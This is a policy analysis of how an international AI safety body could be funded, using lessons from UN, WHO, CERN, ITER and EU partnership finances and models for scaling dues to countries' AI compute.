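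CERN was gentler with Greece, suspending its dues during the debt crisis and working out a payment plan with it. Greece was a small contributor, so the other members could cover the shortfall. If a member stops paying its share of a $1 billion budget, the organisation has to find $10 million if that share is 1%, but $200 million if it is 20%, and it still has to pay salaries while it waits for the money. A body can be generous to small members in real difficulty, but it needs another way to protect itself when a large member stops paying.

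### The UN's cash shortage

In autumn 2025 the UN borrowed $250 million from its Working Capital Fund to pay staff, then $226.9 million from a special account and $130 million from closed war crimes tribunals, according to *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026), an opinion article. A senior official had told a UN committee in October that the tribunals' spare cash was the last buffer. The three loans totalled about $607 million.

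The General Assembly then cut the 2026 budget by $270 million, and the UN abolished about 2,900 posts on January 1. This reduced what members owed, but at a United Nations briefing in May, officials still expected to collect only 91.1% of the year's dues. That implies a shortfall of about $307 million, which is more than the whole Working Capital Fund. In July the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said cash for the regular budget would run out by the end of August unless more arrived.

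An old accounting rule made the shortage worse. At the end of each budget period, the UN had to credit unspent funds to its members, including those in arrears, even if the money was unspent because members had never paid it. Suppose members owe $100 million and pay $85 million, all of which the UN spends. The UN counts the missing $15 million as unspent and takes it off a later bill, so members then owe $85 million. If they again pay 85% of what they owe, the UN gets only about $72 million.

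On June 30, 2026, the General Assembly changed a 75-year-old rule that made the UN credit members with unspent money even if it had never received it. Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026) called the old rule "Kafkaesque". For a four-year trial, the UN will return unspent money only if it has the cash. Under the old rule, it would have had to credit members with $420 million from the regular budget in January 2027, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026), and another $900 million from peacekeeping that July. Ramanathan said the change would keep the UN afloat but that only full payment of dues could solve the problem. A new organisation can write the revised rule into its financial regulations from the start at no cost.

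The UN's finances have improved since the summer. China owed $429 million in the spring, more than the Working Capital Fund holds, but has since paid its regular dues in full. That payment and the American one got the UN past its August deadline. By October members owed the regular budget $1.46 billion, down from $1.87 billion a year earlier, and one member owed over 90% of the remaining debt, according to India's statement in The New Indian Express' *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026). The UN still has almost no reserves to cover another year of late payments. António Guterres has proposed a further budget cut of 1.2% for 2027, but he told members that "efficiency alone cannot compensate for an unstable financial foundation", as quoted in Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026).

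China's case shows that an organisation can run short of cash even if a large member intends to pay. A government that pays in September has met its obligation for the year, but the organisation has to pay salaries from January. The United States has also paid late in normal years since the 1980s, because its financial year starts in October and the UN's starts in January.

### The World Health Organization

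Dues once paid for most of the work of the World Health Organization (WHO). From the 1980s its members held dues almost flat, and voluntary funding, much of it earmarked, paid for most of the budget's growth. By 2020 dues covered less than a fifth of the budget. WHO could work on diseases that donors cared about but often lacked money for its own priorities, such as preparing for emergencies.

In May 2022, the World Health Organization's members agreed to raise dues in stages until they reached half of the 2022–2023 core budget, by 2030–2031 at the latest. Members approved a first rise of 20% for 2024–2025, which took dues from $957 million to about $1.15 billion per two-year budget period. In May 2025 they approved a second rise of 20%.

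By then the United States had announced that it was leaving. President Trump signed the order on January 20, 2025, and the withdrawal took effect on January 22, 2026. The United States had owed 22% of the dues, or about $253 million in 2024–2025. WHO expected the second increase to bring in about $180 million over two years from the other members. Total dues for 2026–2027 would therefore be about $1.07 billion, some 6% less than in the previous two years, even though every remaining member's rate had gone up.

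The loss of voluntary money was much larger. The United States gave WHO about $1.28 billion in 2022–2023, and roughly $1 billion of that was voluntary. WHO cut its planned core budget for 2026–2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion and had to eliminate more than a fifth of its posts.

The United States left WHO without paying its dues for 2024 and 2025, a debt of about $260 million. When Congress approved membership in 1948, it reserved the right to leave if the country gave a year's notice and paid the current year's dues in full. The government gave the notice but said it owed nothing more. WHO has no practical way to collect the money.

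WHO's experience supports higher dues, but perhaps less strongly than it first appears. Dues are easier to plan with than donations, and the remaining members agreed to pay more in a very bad year for aid budgets. But when a member leaves, the organisation loses both its dues and its donations. If WHO had already reached its target of covering half its core budget with dues, American dues would have been about twice as large, and so would the shortfall in dues after the United States left. A lower ceiling on any one member's share of dues, or larger reserves, would have helped.

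### Reserves, deadlines and conditions for starting

A reserve gives an organisation time to cut costs or find other money. The UN's Working Capital Fund holds $250 million. Members advance this money in the same proportions as they pay for the regular budget, so Afghanistan, whose share is 0.005%, advances $12,500. The fund would cover about 26 days of spending in 2026. A full year's dues from the United States are three times the size of the fund.

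While the UN had only weeks of cash left, the IPCC has a much larger reserve for its size, about twice what it spent in 2025. It can therefore keep working until 2028 even if donations stay low.

A sensible minimum reserve would be one year's dues from the largest payer. For an AI body with a budget of $50 million and a 22% ceiling on any member's share, that is $11 million. Members could build it up over five years by together paying an extra $2.2 million a year, or 4.4% of their dues. If the body had to wait two years before it could suspend a member's vote, $22 million would be safer. A lower ceiling would reduce the reserve it needs but increase every other member's bill. Legislatures may also dislike contributing money that sits unspent, and a large reserve may make it harder to convince them that the body needs a bigger budget.

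Deadlines cost less, but they work only if missing them has consequences. UN members are supposed to pay within 30 days of receiving their bills, but in 2026 only 55 of the 193 did so for the regular budget, and the UN doesn't charge interest. The ITU charges no interest for the first three months of the year, an annual rate of 3% for the next three months and 6% after that. A member that paid a bill of 9.54 million francs at the end of December would owe about 358,000 francs in interest. That might get a finance ministry's attention, though a government that has decided not to pay at all will probably ignore the interest too. Some governments can't pay before their legislatures pass a budget, so an AI body could also let members choose between a January and an October deadline, keeping enough cash to cover its own spending until the later payments arrive.

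A founding treaty can also prevent an organisation from starting before enough money is committed. CERN's convention required ratification by at least seven states that together owed at least 75% of the dues, and Switzerland, the host, had to be one of them. Under a rule based only on the number of ratifications, an organisation could start with dozens of small contributors and no large ones.

The share of dues that ratifying states must account for before the treaty takes effect should depend on the ceiling on any one member's share. If the United States and China each owed 22% of an AI body's dues and the treaty required 75%, the body could start without one of them but not without both. A threshold of 80% would give each of them a veto. The treaty that bans nuclear test explosions has a stricter condition, ratification by 44 named states, and it still hasn't entered into force thirty years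 after it opened for signature. A threshold of 50% or 60% of dues and a smaller first-year budget would be safer for a body that could do useful work without the largest powers.

Such thresholds protect an organisation only at the beginning. To limit the damage from later departures, the treaty could require two years' notice and keep dues payable during that time, but WHO's unpaid bill suggests that a departing government may ignore the rule. A deposit would be harder to avoid. If each member deposited a year's dues when it joined and got the money back only after settling its account, the body would already hold the cash when a member stopped paying. The first bill would be twice the usual size, however, and some governments would need to pay it in instalments.

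## How could dues be scaled to a country's AI capacity?

There are three arguments for charging higher dues to countries with more AI capacity: they gain the most from AI, they create most of its risks, or they can best afford to pay. Speeches tend to mix these arguments, but they lead to very different bills, so a finance ministry would care which one the founders chose.

### Gains, risks and ability to pay

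The argument from gains, which Curl favours, works well enough for shipping and trade but is harder to apply to AI, because far more countries use AI than produce it. People in nearly 150 countries use it, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026), while the United States and China largely control the infrastructure. If users gain the most, India should pay a great deal, but if the owners of the leading companies do, the United States should pay most of the dues.

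Basing dues on risk resembles the rule that polluters pay for cleaning up, and it suits a body that tests dangerous models. But compute is only a rough guide to danger. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest runs ordinary products, such as the systems that choose adverts and videos. A charge on all compute would treat those chips the same as the ones that train the most advanced models, and would give no discount to a country whose developers test their models carefully.

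The UN bases its dues on ability to pay. This principle gives the weakest reason to measure AI capacity, because national income already includes what a country earns from AI. A country that grows rich from AI will pay more under the UN's method, after a delay of a few years. Ability to pay also explains why a poor country shouldn't get a large bill just because a foreign company has built a data centre there.

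The next table shows how much the arguments differ when applied to a budget of $300 million. It uses population as a proxy for gains, which assumes that everyone in the world uses AI equally.

| Reason for charging | Measure | United States | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | Population | $12 million | $54 million |
| Ability to pay | National income | $78 million | About $11 million |
| Risk | Compute | $225 million | Less than $15 million |

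People in rich countries use AI more, so the population row overstates India's gains and understates America's. India's compute figure is an upper limit, because all the countries outside the United States, China and the European Union (EU) together have only about 5% of the world's compute. Even so, no single measure would satisfy both the Indian and American governments, and the most likely compromise is a formula that combines income with some measure of AI capacity.

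### What to measure

| Measure | Who can check it | How a member could lower its bill |
|---|---|---|
| Installed compute | Outsiders, with wide margins of error | Hide chips or rent them abroad |
| Training runs | Mainly the developer | Understate them or train abroad |
| AI revenue | Auditors, where companies report it separately | Let companies book sales in another country |
| Researchers | Outsiders, once members agree on a definition | Reclassify jobs |
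| Composite index | Whoever compiles it | Lobby for different weights |

Installed compute is the measure of AI capacity with the best data. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Most of the world's supply therefore passes through a few factories and customs offices. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which compares a chip's peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100. The Stanford report puts world capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents.

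The best-known estimate of national shares, based on a list of large computing clusters, put the United States at about three-quarters of world performance in May 2025 and China at 15%, Epoch AI reported. That list covered perhaps 10–20% of the world's total. A newer estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and finds that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The two estimates are fairly close for the United States, but China's dues would be quite different depending on which was used.

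A country's dues would also depend on the unit used to measure capacity. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reported from the same Epoch AI analysis that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the computing performance, because its chips are slower on average. Measured by the electricity the chips draw, its share is around 11%, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. China would presumably argue for performance, but performance can be defined in several ways. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while its raw compute grew 2.6 times, so members with the newest chips would prefer dues based on raw compute.

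Outsiders can estimate a data centre's computing capacity without its owner's help. In November 2026, for example, Epoch AI published an estimate for a data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, that belongs to Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to count the cooling units on the buildings and work out how much power the computers inside could use. They then used Huawei's sales over time to infer which chips were there. They estimated that about 81,000 H100-equivalents were in operation (90% confidence interval: 36,000 to 141,000), roughly 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A government could fairly object to dues based on this estimate, because the top of the interval is almost four times the bottom.

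Careless counting can produce much larger errors. A ranking by the chart site Voronoi (2025) put the United Arab Emirates second in the world, with more than 23 million H100-equivalents from about 188,000 chips. Each chip would have to be as fast as 120 H100s, but Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips are only about 2.5 times as fast as one. Most of the total probably comes from a single campus in Abu Dhabi, which Epoch AI's database lists as planned for 2030 with 20 million H100-equivalents. A treaty should therefore count only working chips.

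It should also require new figures every year. If compute keeps growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, the world will have more than 17 times as much after three years. A scale set for three years, like the UN's, would then bill countries based on outdated shares of the world's compute.

If dues are meant to reflect risk, training runs are a better basis than installed chips. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) notes that a developer can calculate the compute before it releases a model, and that a cloud provider can confirm the figure without revealing trade secrets. It also warns that some models trained with little compute may be dangerous and some trained with a lot may not be. Our World in Data already publishes a count by country, *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026), which assigns each model trained with more than 10²³ operations to the country of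 its main developer. A chart by the writer Poleg instead splits the compute of jointly developed models equally between the countries involved, and it attributes nearly all the estimated training compute for frontier models to the United States and China.

Public estimates of training compute can be badly wrong. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026) that public estimates of the compute used to train Anthropic's Claude models had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outsiders couldn't have corrected the estimates without him. A dues scale based on them would have charged the United States for compute its companies never used.

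backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the statement "really bad news" for agreements that rely on counting compute, because models may become dangerous with less compute than the agreements' designers assumed. Another user replied that the statement covers only "most" models, so the largest may have used more. Training totals also don't show how developers spend the compute. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training for one version of OpenAI's o1 model took less than 10% as much compute as the basic training of the earlier GPT-4o, yet it improved performance far more per operation. This is a reason to base dues on a count of installed chips instead, which at least measures a resource that developers still need. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

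Scaling dues to AI revenue would make them even more lopsided. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, so if those eight companies were the whole industry, China would owe only about 9% of the dues. One advantage of using revenue is that accountants already audit it. But Google and Meta use AI to sell more advertising and don't report how much of that income comes from AI, and some Chinese companies also earn money from AI indirectly. Multinationals also have long experience of booking profits in low-tax countries.

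Scaling dues by the number of AI researchers requires deciding which country each researcher belongs to. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, found that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers either come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count would be a poor basis for dues because it includes researchers by origin, and India shouldn't have to pay for an Indian engineer who works in California. Counting by workplace is fairer, although members would argue about whether a data engineer or a doctoral student is an AI researcher.

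A composite index could combine all of these measures. It would have many possible components, since *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements. Countries could negotiate over every weight, and Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, an index of this kind, lets users set their own. Dues also require each country's share of a total, but an index tends to give scores, and a country that scores 60 doesn't necessarily have twice the capacity of one that scores 30. Compute has faults as a measure, but it can be added up across countries to calculate those shares.

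### Where a chip counts

In 2023–2025, a nominally Singaporean company called Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion. It installed servers in data centres elsewhere in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, according to Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*. A body that charged for compute could bill the countries that host the data centres, Singapore as the company's nominal home, or China as the home of its customers. If each chip is as fast as one H100 and compute determines half of a $300 million budget, these chips would account for about $1.2 million a year in dues. Singapore's whole bill for the same budget would be $1.4 million on the UN's scale.

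Charging the country where the chips are located has practical advantages. Its government can inspect the data centre, satellites can photograph it, and it is much harder to move than a ship's registration. But the host country may gain little from the chips beyond some jobs and taxes, while facing a large demand for electricity. The planned campus in Abu Dhabi would make the Emirates one of the largest contributors, even though American companies are to help operate the campus.

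Billing by the owner's home country would increase the United States' share of the dues. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Other American companies own some of the rest. Counting by headquarters and counting by territory can give opposite impressions of a country. Liu and Turobov link Swiss companies to nine positions in the AI supply chain but find only one on Swiss territory, while Vietnamese companies hold one position and Vietnam hosts four. They caution that neither connection proves that a government controls the activity. Owners can also set up subsidiaries abroad, so a company's official nationality may be uninformative, as with Megaspeed.

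The arguments from gains and risk best support counting compute toward the country of whoever uses it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use and rent it from cloud companies. Counting by user instead of owner doesn't change the American total when both companies are American, but it matters a great deal for China. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely rented chips make up almost half of China's AI compute. Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much Chinese customers rent. If providers track the figure, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* found no sign that they publish it.

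Location therefore seems the best starting point, with a correction for foreign ownership. The body could count half of each foreign-owned data centre's capacity towards the host and half towards the owner's home country, much as Poleg's chart splits jointly developed models. That would halve the bill for a country like Malaysia without requiring anyone to identify the customers. Once cloud companies disclose their customers' nationalities, the body could move towards charging the customers' home countries.

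### A budget of $300 million

A simple formula can combine ability to pay with AI capacity:

**Member's share = w × its share of national income + (1 − w) × its share of compute**

The founders choose the weight w, a number between 0 and 1. Dues depend only on income when w = 1 and only on compute when w = 0. Each member's share is measured against the members' combined total, so the shares add up to 100%.

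The example below uses the 2025 estimates of compute that Abecassis and colleagues cite: 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 5% for the EU, which leaves 5% for everyone else. Their approximate shares of world income are 26%, 17%, 18% and 39%, respectively. With w = 0.5, the American share of dues is half of 26% plus half of 75%, or 50.5%. The United States would owe $151.5 million, about twice what it would owe on income alone.

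The body then applies a floor. Suppose the 50 smallest members together have 0.1% of world income and no significant compute. The formula would charge them about $3,000 each, which is barely worth collecting. A floor of 0.01% raises that to $30,000 each, or $1.5 million in total. The tables below leave out the floor because it changes no figure by more than $1 million.

The ceiling matters much more. If no member can owe more than 22%, the United States pays $66 million, and the other members cover the remaining $85.5 million of its uncapped dues in proportion to their own shares. That would raise China's share from 16% to about 25%, which is also above the ceiling, so a second round spreads China's excess over the members still below it.

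| With a 22% ceiling | Income only (w = 1) | Half and half (w = 0.5) | Compute only (w = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $66.0 million | $66.0 million | $66.0 million |
| China | $53.8 million | $66.0 million | $66.0 million |
| EU's 27 members | $56.9 million | $57.7 million | $84.0 million |
| All other members | $123.3 million | $110.3 million | $84.0 million |

The United States owes the same amount in every column because it has more than 22% of world income, which is enough to reach the ceiling. Its large share of compute therefore adds nothing to its dues. Moving from income alone to an equal mix of income and compute raises China's dues by $12 million and lowers those of the other members outside the EU by $13 million.

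If dues depended only on compute, the EU's members would pay a disproportionate 28% of the budget with 5% of the compute, because they have more chips relative to their income than most of the other countries below the ceiling. The body could avoid this by dividing the dues above the ceiling among those countries according to income. The EU's bill would then be about $59 million, close to its bill in the other two columns.

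With an equal mix and a 22% ceiling, only the 10% of compute held outside the United States and China affects any country's dues, so measuring American and Chinese data centres would not change what either country owes. American compute would matter only if the founders set the ceiling above 26%. With a 30% ceiling and the same mix, the United States would owe $90 million, China about $68 million, the EU's members $49 million and the rest $93 million.

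Newer data could also change which countries reach the ceiling. If the United States has 72% of compute and China 10%, as the customs records suggest, and the EU still has 5%, China's bill under the 22% ceiling falls to about $62 million, and the countries outside the three large economies together pay about $9 million more. Choosing between two reasonable estimates from the same research group would shift more money than many members would each pay in total.

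### Without the United States

The United States might not join the body. On September 23, 2026, France convened the UN Security Council's first meeting focused on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the meeting that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). China took the opposite position. Compulsory dues to a permanent body go well beyond dialogue, so the current US administration seems unlikely to accept them. It doesn't oppose every agreement, since the Center also describes a narrow deal with China on AI incidents, but that kind of deal needs no shared budget.

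The next table again weights income and compute equally and uses the same $300 million budget. Some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Equal mix (w = 0.5) | US in, 22% ceiling | US out, 22% ceiling | US in, no ceiling | US out, no ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $66.0 million | – | $151.5 million | – |
| China | $66.0 million | $66.0 million | $48.0 million | $124.5 million |
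| EU's 27 members | $57.7 million | $88.6 million | $34.5 million | $66.5 million |
| All other members | $110.3 million | $145.4 million | $66.0 million | $109.1 million |

Without the United States, China's dues stay the same because it already pays the maximum under the ceiling. The other members therefore cover all of the missing $66 million, and the EU's annual bill rises by $31 million, an increase of more than half. Europeans might reasonably ask why they should pay more to replace the richest country in the world when China, with 60% of the remaining compute, does not.

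Even if the body gave up the whole $66 million and spent only $234 million, the EU and the other members would together pay around $15 million more than they did when the United States belonged. This is because China's maximum would fall with the budget, to about $51 million.

Without a ceiling on dues, China would pay 41% of the budget of a body that excluded the United States. Most other members would save a lot of money, but few Western governments would want an AI safety body to depend so heavily on China. If the United States joined a body without a ceiling, it would provide just over half the budget, and its departure would leave the body without most of its funding.

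A compromise might be to raise the ceiling only for dues that fund particular programmes. The body could keep a 22% ceiling for salaries and other fixed costs, and charge for model testing according to where the tested developers are based. If the United States then left, the body would lose much of the testing work as well as the money for it. But it would still lose access to the most important models, which is a bigger problem than the missing dues.

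### Investment, secrecy and votes

A compute charge would not lead any company to cancel a data centre, because the charge is small and the company's government pays it. Governments that want more data centres may still complain that it penalises investment. In the example with an equal mix, compute determines $150 million of the budget, or about $9 a year for each of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents. A country below the ceiling would pay about $15 for each one, because it would take on part of the excess from the United States and China. By comparison, Megaspeed's servers cost roughly $34,000 per chip.

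Horinger's entire capacity would add about $700,000 a year to a country's dues before any ceiling, or between $300,000 and $1.2 million given the range of Epoch AI's estimate. China would pay none of this while its dues were at the ceiling. The objection is stronger for a very expensive body. With a budget of $10 billion, the charge would be around $290 a year per H100-equivalent before any ceiling, and a finance ministry might question whether a large foreign-owned data centre was worth having.

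Members might also hide their compute to save money. Some already hide it for other reasons. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. The difference between those figures is nearly 8% of the world total in the Stanford report, which would be worth over $11 million a year in dues if there were no ceiling. In October 2026 Malaysia intercepted AI servers worth $12.2 million that the shipper had declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

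A scale based on each government's own report of its compute would fail even if governments were honest, because a government may not know how much compute its country has. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister has since asked the United States for the names of companies importing Nvidia chips into Malaysia, because his own officials lack proper records.

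Dues would add little to the reasons countries already have for hiding their AI capacity. A country that concealed 100,000 H100-equivalents, worth more than $3 billion, would save perhaps $1.5 million a year. Members at the ceiling would save nothing, which is one advantage of having a ceiling. The body could also use outside estimates and charge a member for the top of the estimated range unless the member opened its records. If a site like Horinger belonged to a member below the ceiling, the body would bill that member for 141,000 H100-equivalents at the site until the member proved there were fewer.

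Capacity figures could be much more accurate if companies opened their records to auditors. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log how many chip-hours each task uses and let auditors check the logs. They argue that strong auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. They designed the scheme to verify a slowdown in AI research, and it tracks chip use in far more detail than dues would require. It also depends on companies agreeing to the audits. Counting the chips in each data centre would be enough for dues, though it would still require inspectors whom both the host country and the chips' owner trusted.

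The hardest objection to scaling dues is that countries that pay more may expect more control. CERN and the UN General Assembly give each member one vote, but large contributors have not always accepted this. In 1985 the US Congress decided to limit American dues to 20% of the UN budget unless members' votes on budget matters were proportional to their payments. The General Assembly kept one vote per member, but in 1986 it agreed to seek consensus on the budget, which gave large contributors a way to resist increases.

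An AI body could write a similar compromise into its treaty. Each member would have one vote on scientific and safety matters, while the budget would need the support of most members and of members that together pay most of the dues. With an equal mix and a 22% ceiling, the United States and China would together pay 44%, so they couldn't block a budget that everyone else supported. Without a ceiling, the United States could block it alone. The ceiling makes the scale largely unresponsive to AI capacity, but it would also protect smaller members' influence, which they might consider worth the higher dues.

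## What is a company's contribution in kind worth?

Dues are paid in money, but a contribution of computing time or staff has no obvious value, so someone has to estimate it. Both the company and the body have reasons to want a high estimate. It makes the company look more generous and lets it ask for more in return, and it lets the body report a bigger budget. But a body that overvalues these contributions may promise its members more work than it can pay for.

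### What companies can give

| Contribution | What it saves the body | What the body still pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Compute credits | Renting chips, or fees for using a model | Engineers to run the work |
| Hardware | Buying chips | Electricity, a building, technicians |
| Model access | Usage fees, if the model is on sale | Testers and secure facilities |
| Data | Collecting it | Checking it and protecting privacy |
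| Seconded staff | A salary, if the body would have filled the post | Supervision, and later a replacement |

A gift in kind can save the body much less than the gift is worth. Megaspeed's servers cost roughly $34,000 per chip, and at that price 1,000 donated chips would be worth $34 million. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to run them non-stop would cost about $1 million a year. A body with space in a university data centre could easily cover that, but one without a data centre would have to build or rent one first and might do better to decline the chips.

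Staff are harder to value. Suppose a company lends the body an engineer with a $400,000 salary to fill a job that would have paid $150,000. The company gives up $400,000 and the body saves $150,000, or nothing if it had no such vacancy. But an engineer who knows how the company trains its models may be worth more than either figure, because the body couldn't hire that person on its own pay scale.

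Access to an unreleased model has no market price at all, so any dollar value would be arbitrary.

### ITER's agreed values

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, has seven members: the EU, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. Its donors are governments, but few organisations have handled such large contributions in kind. The EU covers about 45% of the construction costs and the others about 9% each, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Annual report on EU joint undertakings for the 2024 financial year* (2025). The members pay mainly by having their industries build parts of the reactor. ITER Organization's *2024 Financial Report* (2025) lists €386 million in cash contributions and €216 million in kind.

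The same part can cost very different amounts in China and in Germany. The members therefore agreed in advance what each part was worth, using a currency invented for the project, the ITER Unit of Account. ITER Organization explains that the unit gives members a stable basis for sharing the work while exchange rates, wages and material prices change over years of construction. A member earns the agreed credit whatever it spends, so a part with a credit of 100 units still earns 100 if it costs the equivalent of 150 to make. The credits change when the members agree to alter the project, and ITER Organization updates the figures every year.

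This system protects ITER's budget from a supplier's cost overruns, but the members still have to pay for them. In 2024 ITER proposed a new schedule that delays the start of operation until 2035. The European Court of Auditors reported that, mainly as a result, the agency that manages Europe's share raised its estimate of the total cost from €21.6 billion to €25.8 billion. A company that had made an AI body such an open-ended promise would probably try to renegotiate.

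An AI body could copy ITER by agreeing a credit for each hour on a particular type of chip. It would have to revise the credit often, because the price of computing falls as better chips arrive, and a value fixed for ten years would soon overstate what donors were giving. But ITER's practice of specifying exactly what a member must deliver is worth copying. If a company promises a number of hours on a named chip, it can't reduce its contribution by raising its prices, as it could if it promised a dollar value of computing.

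### Certified costs in EU partnerships

The EU runs several research partnerships with industry, called joint undertakings. It contributes cash, and companies must contribute a minimum amount, mostly in kind. According to the European Court of Auditors, a company's in-kind contribution is what it spent on a joint project minus any public money it received for the work. A company that spent €10 million and received a €3 million grant has contributed €7 million. The partnership then validates the certified costs and enters them in its accounts. Since 2021, only costs eligible for EU funding have counted.

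Valuing a contribution at the company's costs prevents the company from claiming the retail price of its own products. However, some partnerships also let companies count "additional activities", meaning related work outside the joint programme. In the hydrogen partnership for 2014–2020, companies had a minimum target of €380 million and reported €1,185 million, but €1,039 million of that was for additional activities. The European Court of Auditors doesn't audit this work, and warns that it may do less for a partnership's goals because it doesn't have to compete for funding.

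The same pattern appears in the totals for all eight partnerships of that period. Companies and other non-EU members reported 131% of their target for additional activities but only 83% of their target for cash and joint projects. Under similar rules, a cloud company could count a data centre it was already building in Kenya as a contribution to an AI body. The EU's current health partnership limits the problem by capping additional activities at 40% of companies' contributions in kind.

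EuroHPC, which buys supercomputers for European researchers and increasingly for AI, has received only a small fraction of the contributions planned from its private members. *Compute for Good* (Bas and Acelas, 2024) describes a budget of about €7 billion for 2021–2027, of which €900 million is to come from these members. By the end of 2024, they had contributed €2.8 million, or 0.3% of the target. In the previous programme, they contributed €20 million of a planned €420 million.

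The rules explain most of this shortfall. Companies can earn credit only through innovation grants, which make up about 3% of the money EuroHPC gets from the EU's main research programme. They can't earn it for investments such as buying supercomputers and setting up "AI factories", which are about 70% of EuroHPC's activities. The European Court of Auditors pointed this out in its reports for 2022 and 2023, and EuroHPC told its own board in 2024 that the target was unachievable. An eighth of the planned budget depends on contributions that the rules make almost impossible. An AI body could avoid this by leaving company support out of its budget until companies sign agreements to provide it.

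### The medicines programme

The Innovative Medicines Initiative (IMI) began in 2008 as a partnership between the EU and EFPIA, the European drug industry's trade association. A broader partnership, the Innovative Health Initiative (IHI), replaced it in 2021. Under IMI, the EU matches what large drug companies put in, but its money goes to the universities and other public partners that work with them, not to the companies. EFPIA's *In-kind contributions to IMI projects* gives an example in which a company contribution worth €5 million brings in €5 million in grants. Valuation is therefore unusually important, because each euro by which a company overstates its contribution could bring another euro of public money to research that the companies want.

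EFPIA's *Industries contribution to IMI projects* lists what counts as a contribution in kind: mostly staff time, but also supplies, samples, data, subcontracted work, cash for partners and the depreciation of equipment. Counting depreciation would suit an AI body that borrows hardware. If a company lends a $30,000 chip with a five-year life for one year, it contributes $6,000.

In its *Report on the annual accounts* of IMI (2012), the European Court of Auditors found that IMI didn't approve a method for valuing companies' contributions in kind until November 2011, nearly four years after the EU set IMI up. Nobody certified or audited the contributions that year. The grant agreements also gave the court no right to audit them, although the court expected them to reach about €1 billion.

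EFPIA responded to such criticism in a later statement, saying that the court's job is to check how the EU's money is spent and that the companies receive none of it. It added that auditors certify each company's method and that IMI sends auditors into companies. But only the industry's total contribution is public, so outsiders can't compare one company's claims with another's.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that opposes corporate lobbying in the EU, found these checks weak. Its report *More private than public* (2020) points out that each company chose the firm that audited its contribution. It also cites an official evaluation which found that companies often refused to show their timesheets, saying these could reveal other projects. Companies could even claim as contributions the hours their staff spent in the groups that planned IMI's research.

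Missing timesheets matter because staff costs are easy to get wrong. The errors that the European Court of Auditors finds in EU partnerships mainly involve staff costs. When IMI audited some of its early grants, it found errors worth 6.84% of the amounts claimed, and the rate for grants from the next programme was 3.6%. These figures cover only partners that received public money. Companies may be more careful, but without timesheets it is difficult to tell.

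Critics also objected to the companies' influence over what IMI studied. A topic suggested by its scientific committee didn't become a project unless a company would match the funding. Corporate Europe Observatory compared IMI's projects with 25 research priorities from the World Health Organization. It found no projects on hearing loss, tobacco use or severe bleeding after childbirth, and almost nothing on malaria or HIV. It also quoted an earlier EFPIA statement that some projects "replicate work that individual companies would have had to do anyway". If so, part of what the companies contributed was research they would have paid for without IMI, although IMI may have led them to share more of it.

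EFPIA called the campaign group's report a "biased, misrepresentation" and pointed to more than 100 projects and 136 validated biomarkers, which are measurable signs of disease. It had argued earlier that IMI's agenda matched the World Health Organization's priorities, including cancer and diabetes. The two sides largely agree on who wrote the agenda. EFPIA says that companies receive no EU funding because they "usually define the topic texts", and that an independent panel chooses the public partners. After exchanging letters with IMI, the campaign group changed one subtitle, in the section on Ebola.

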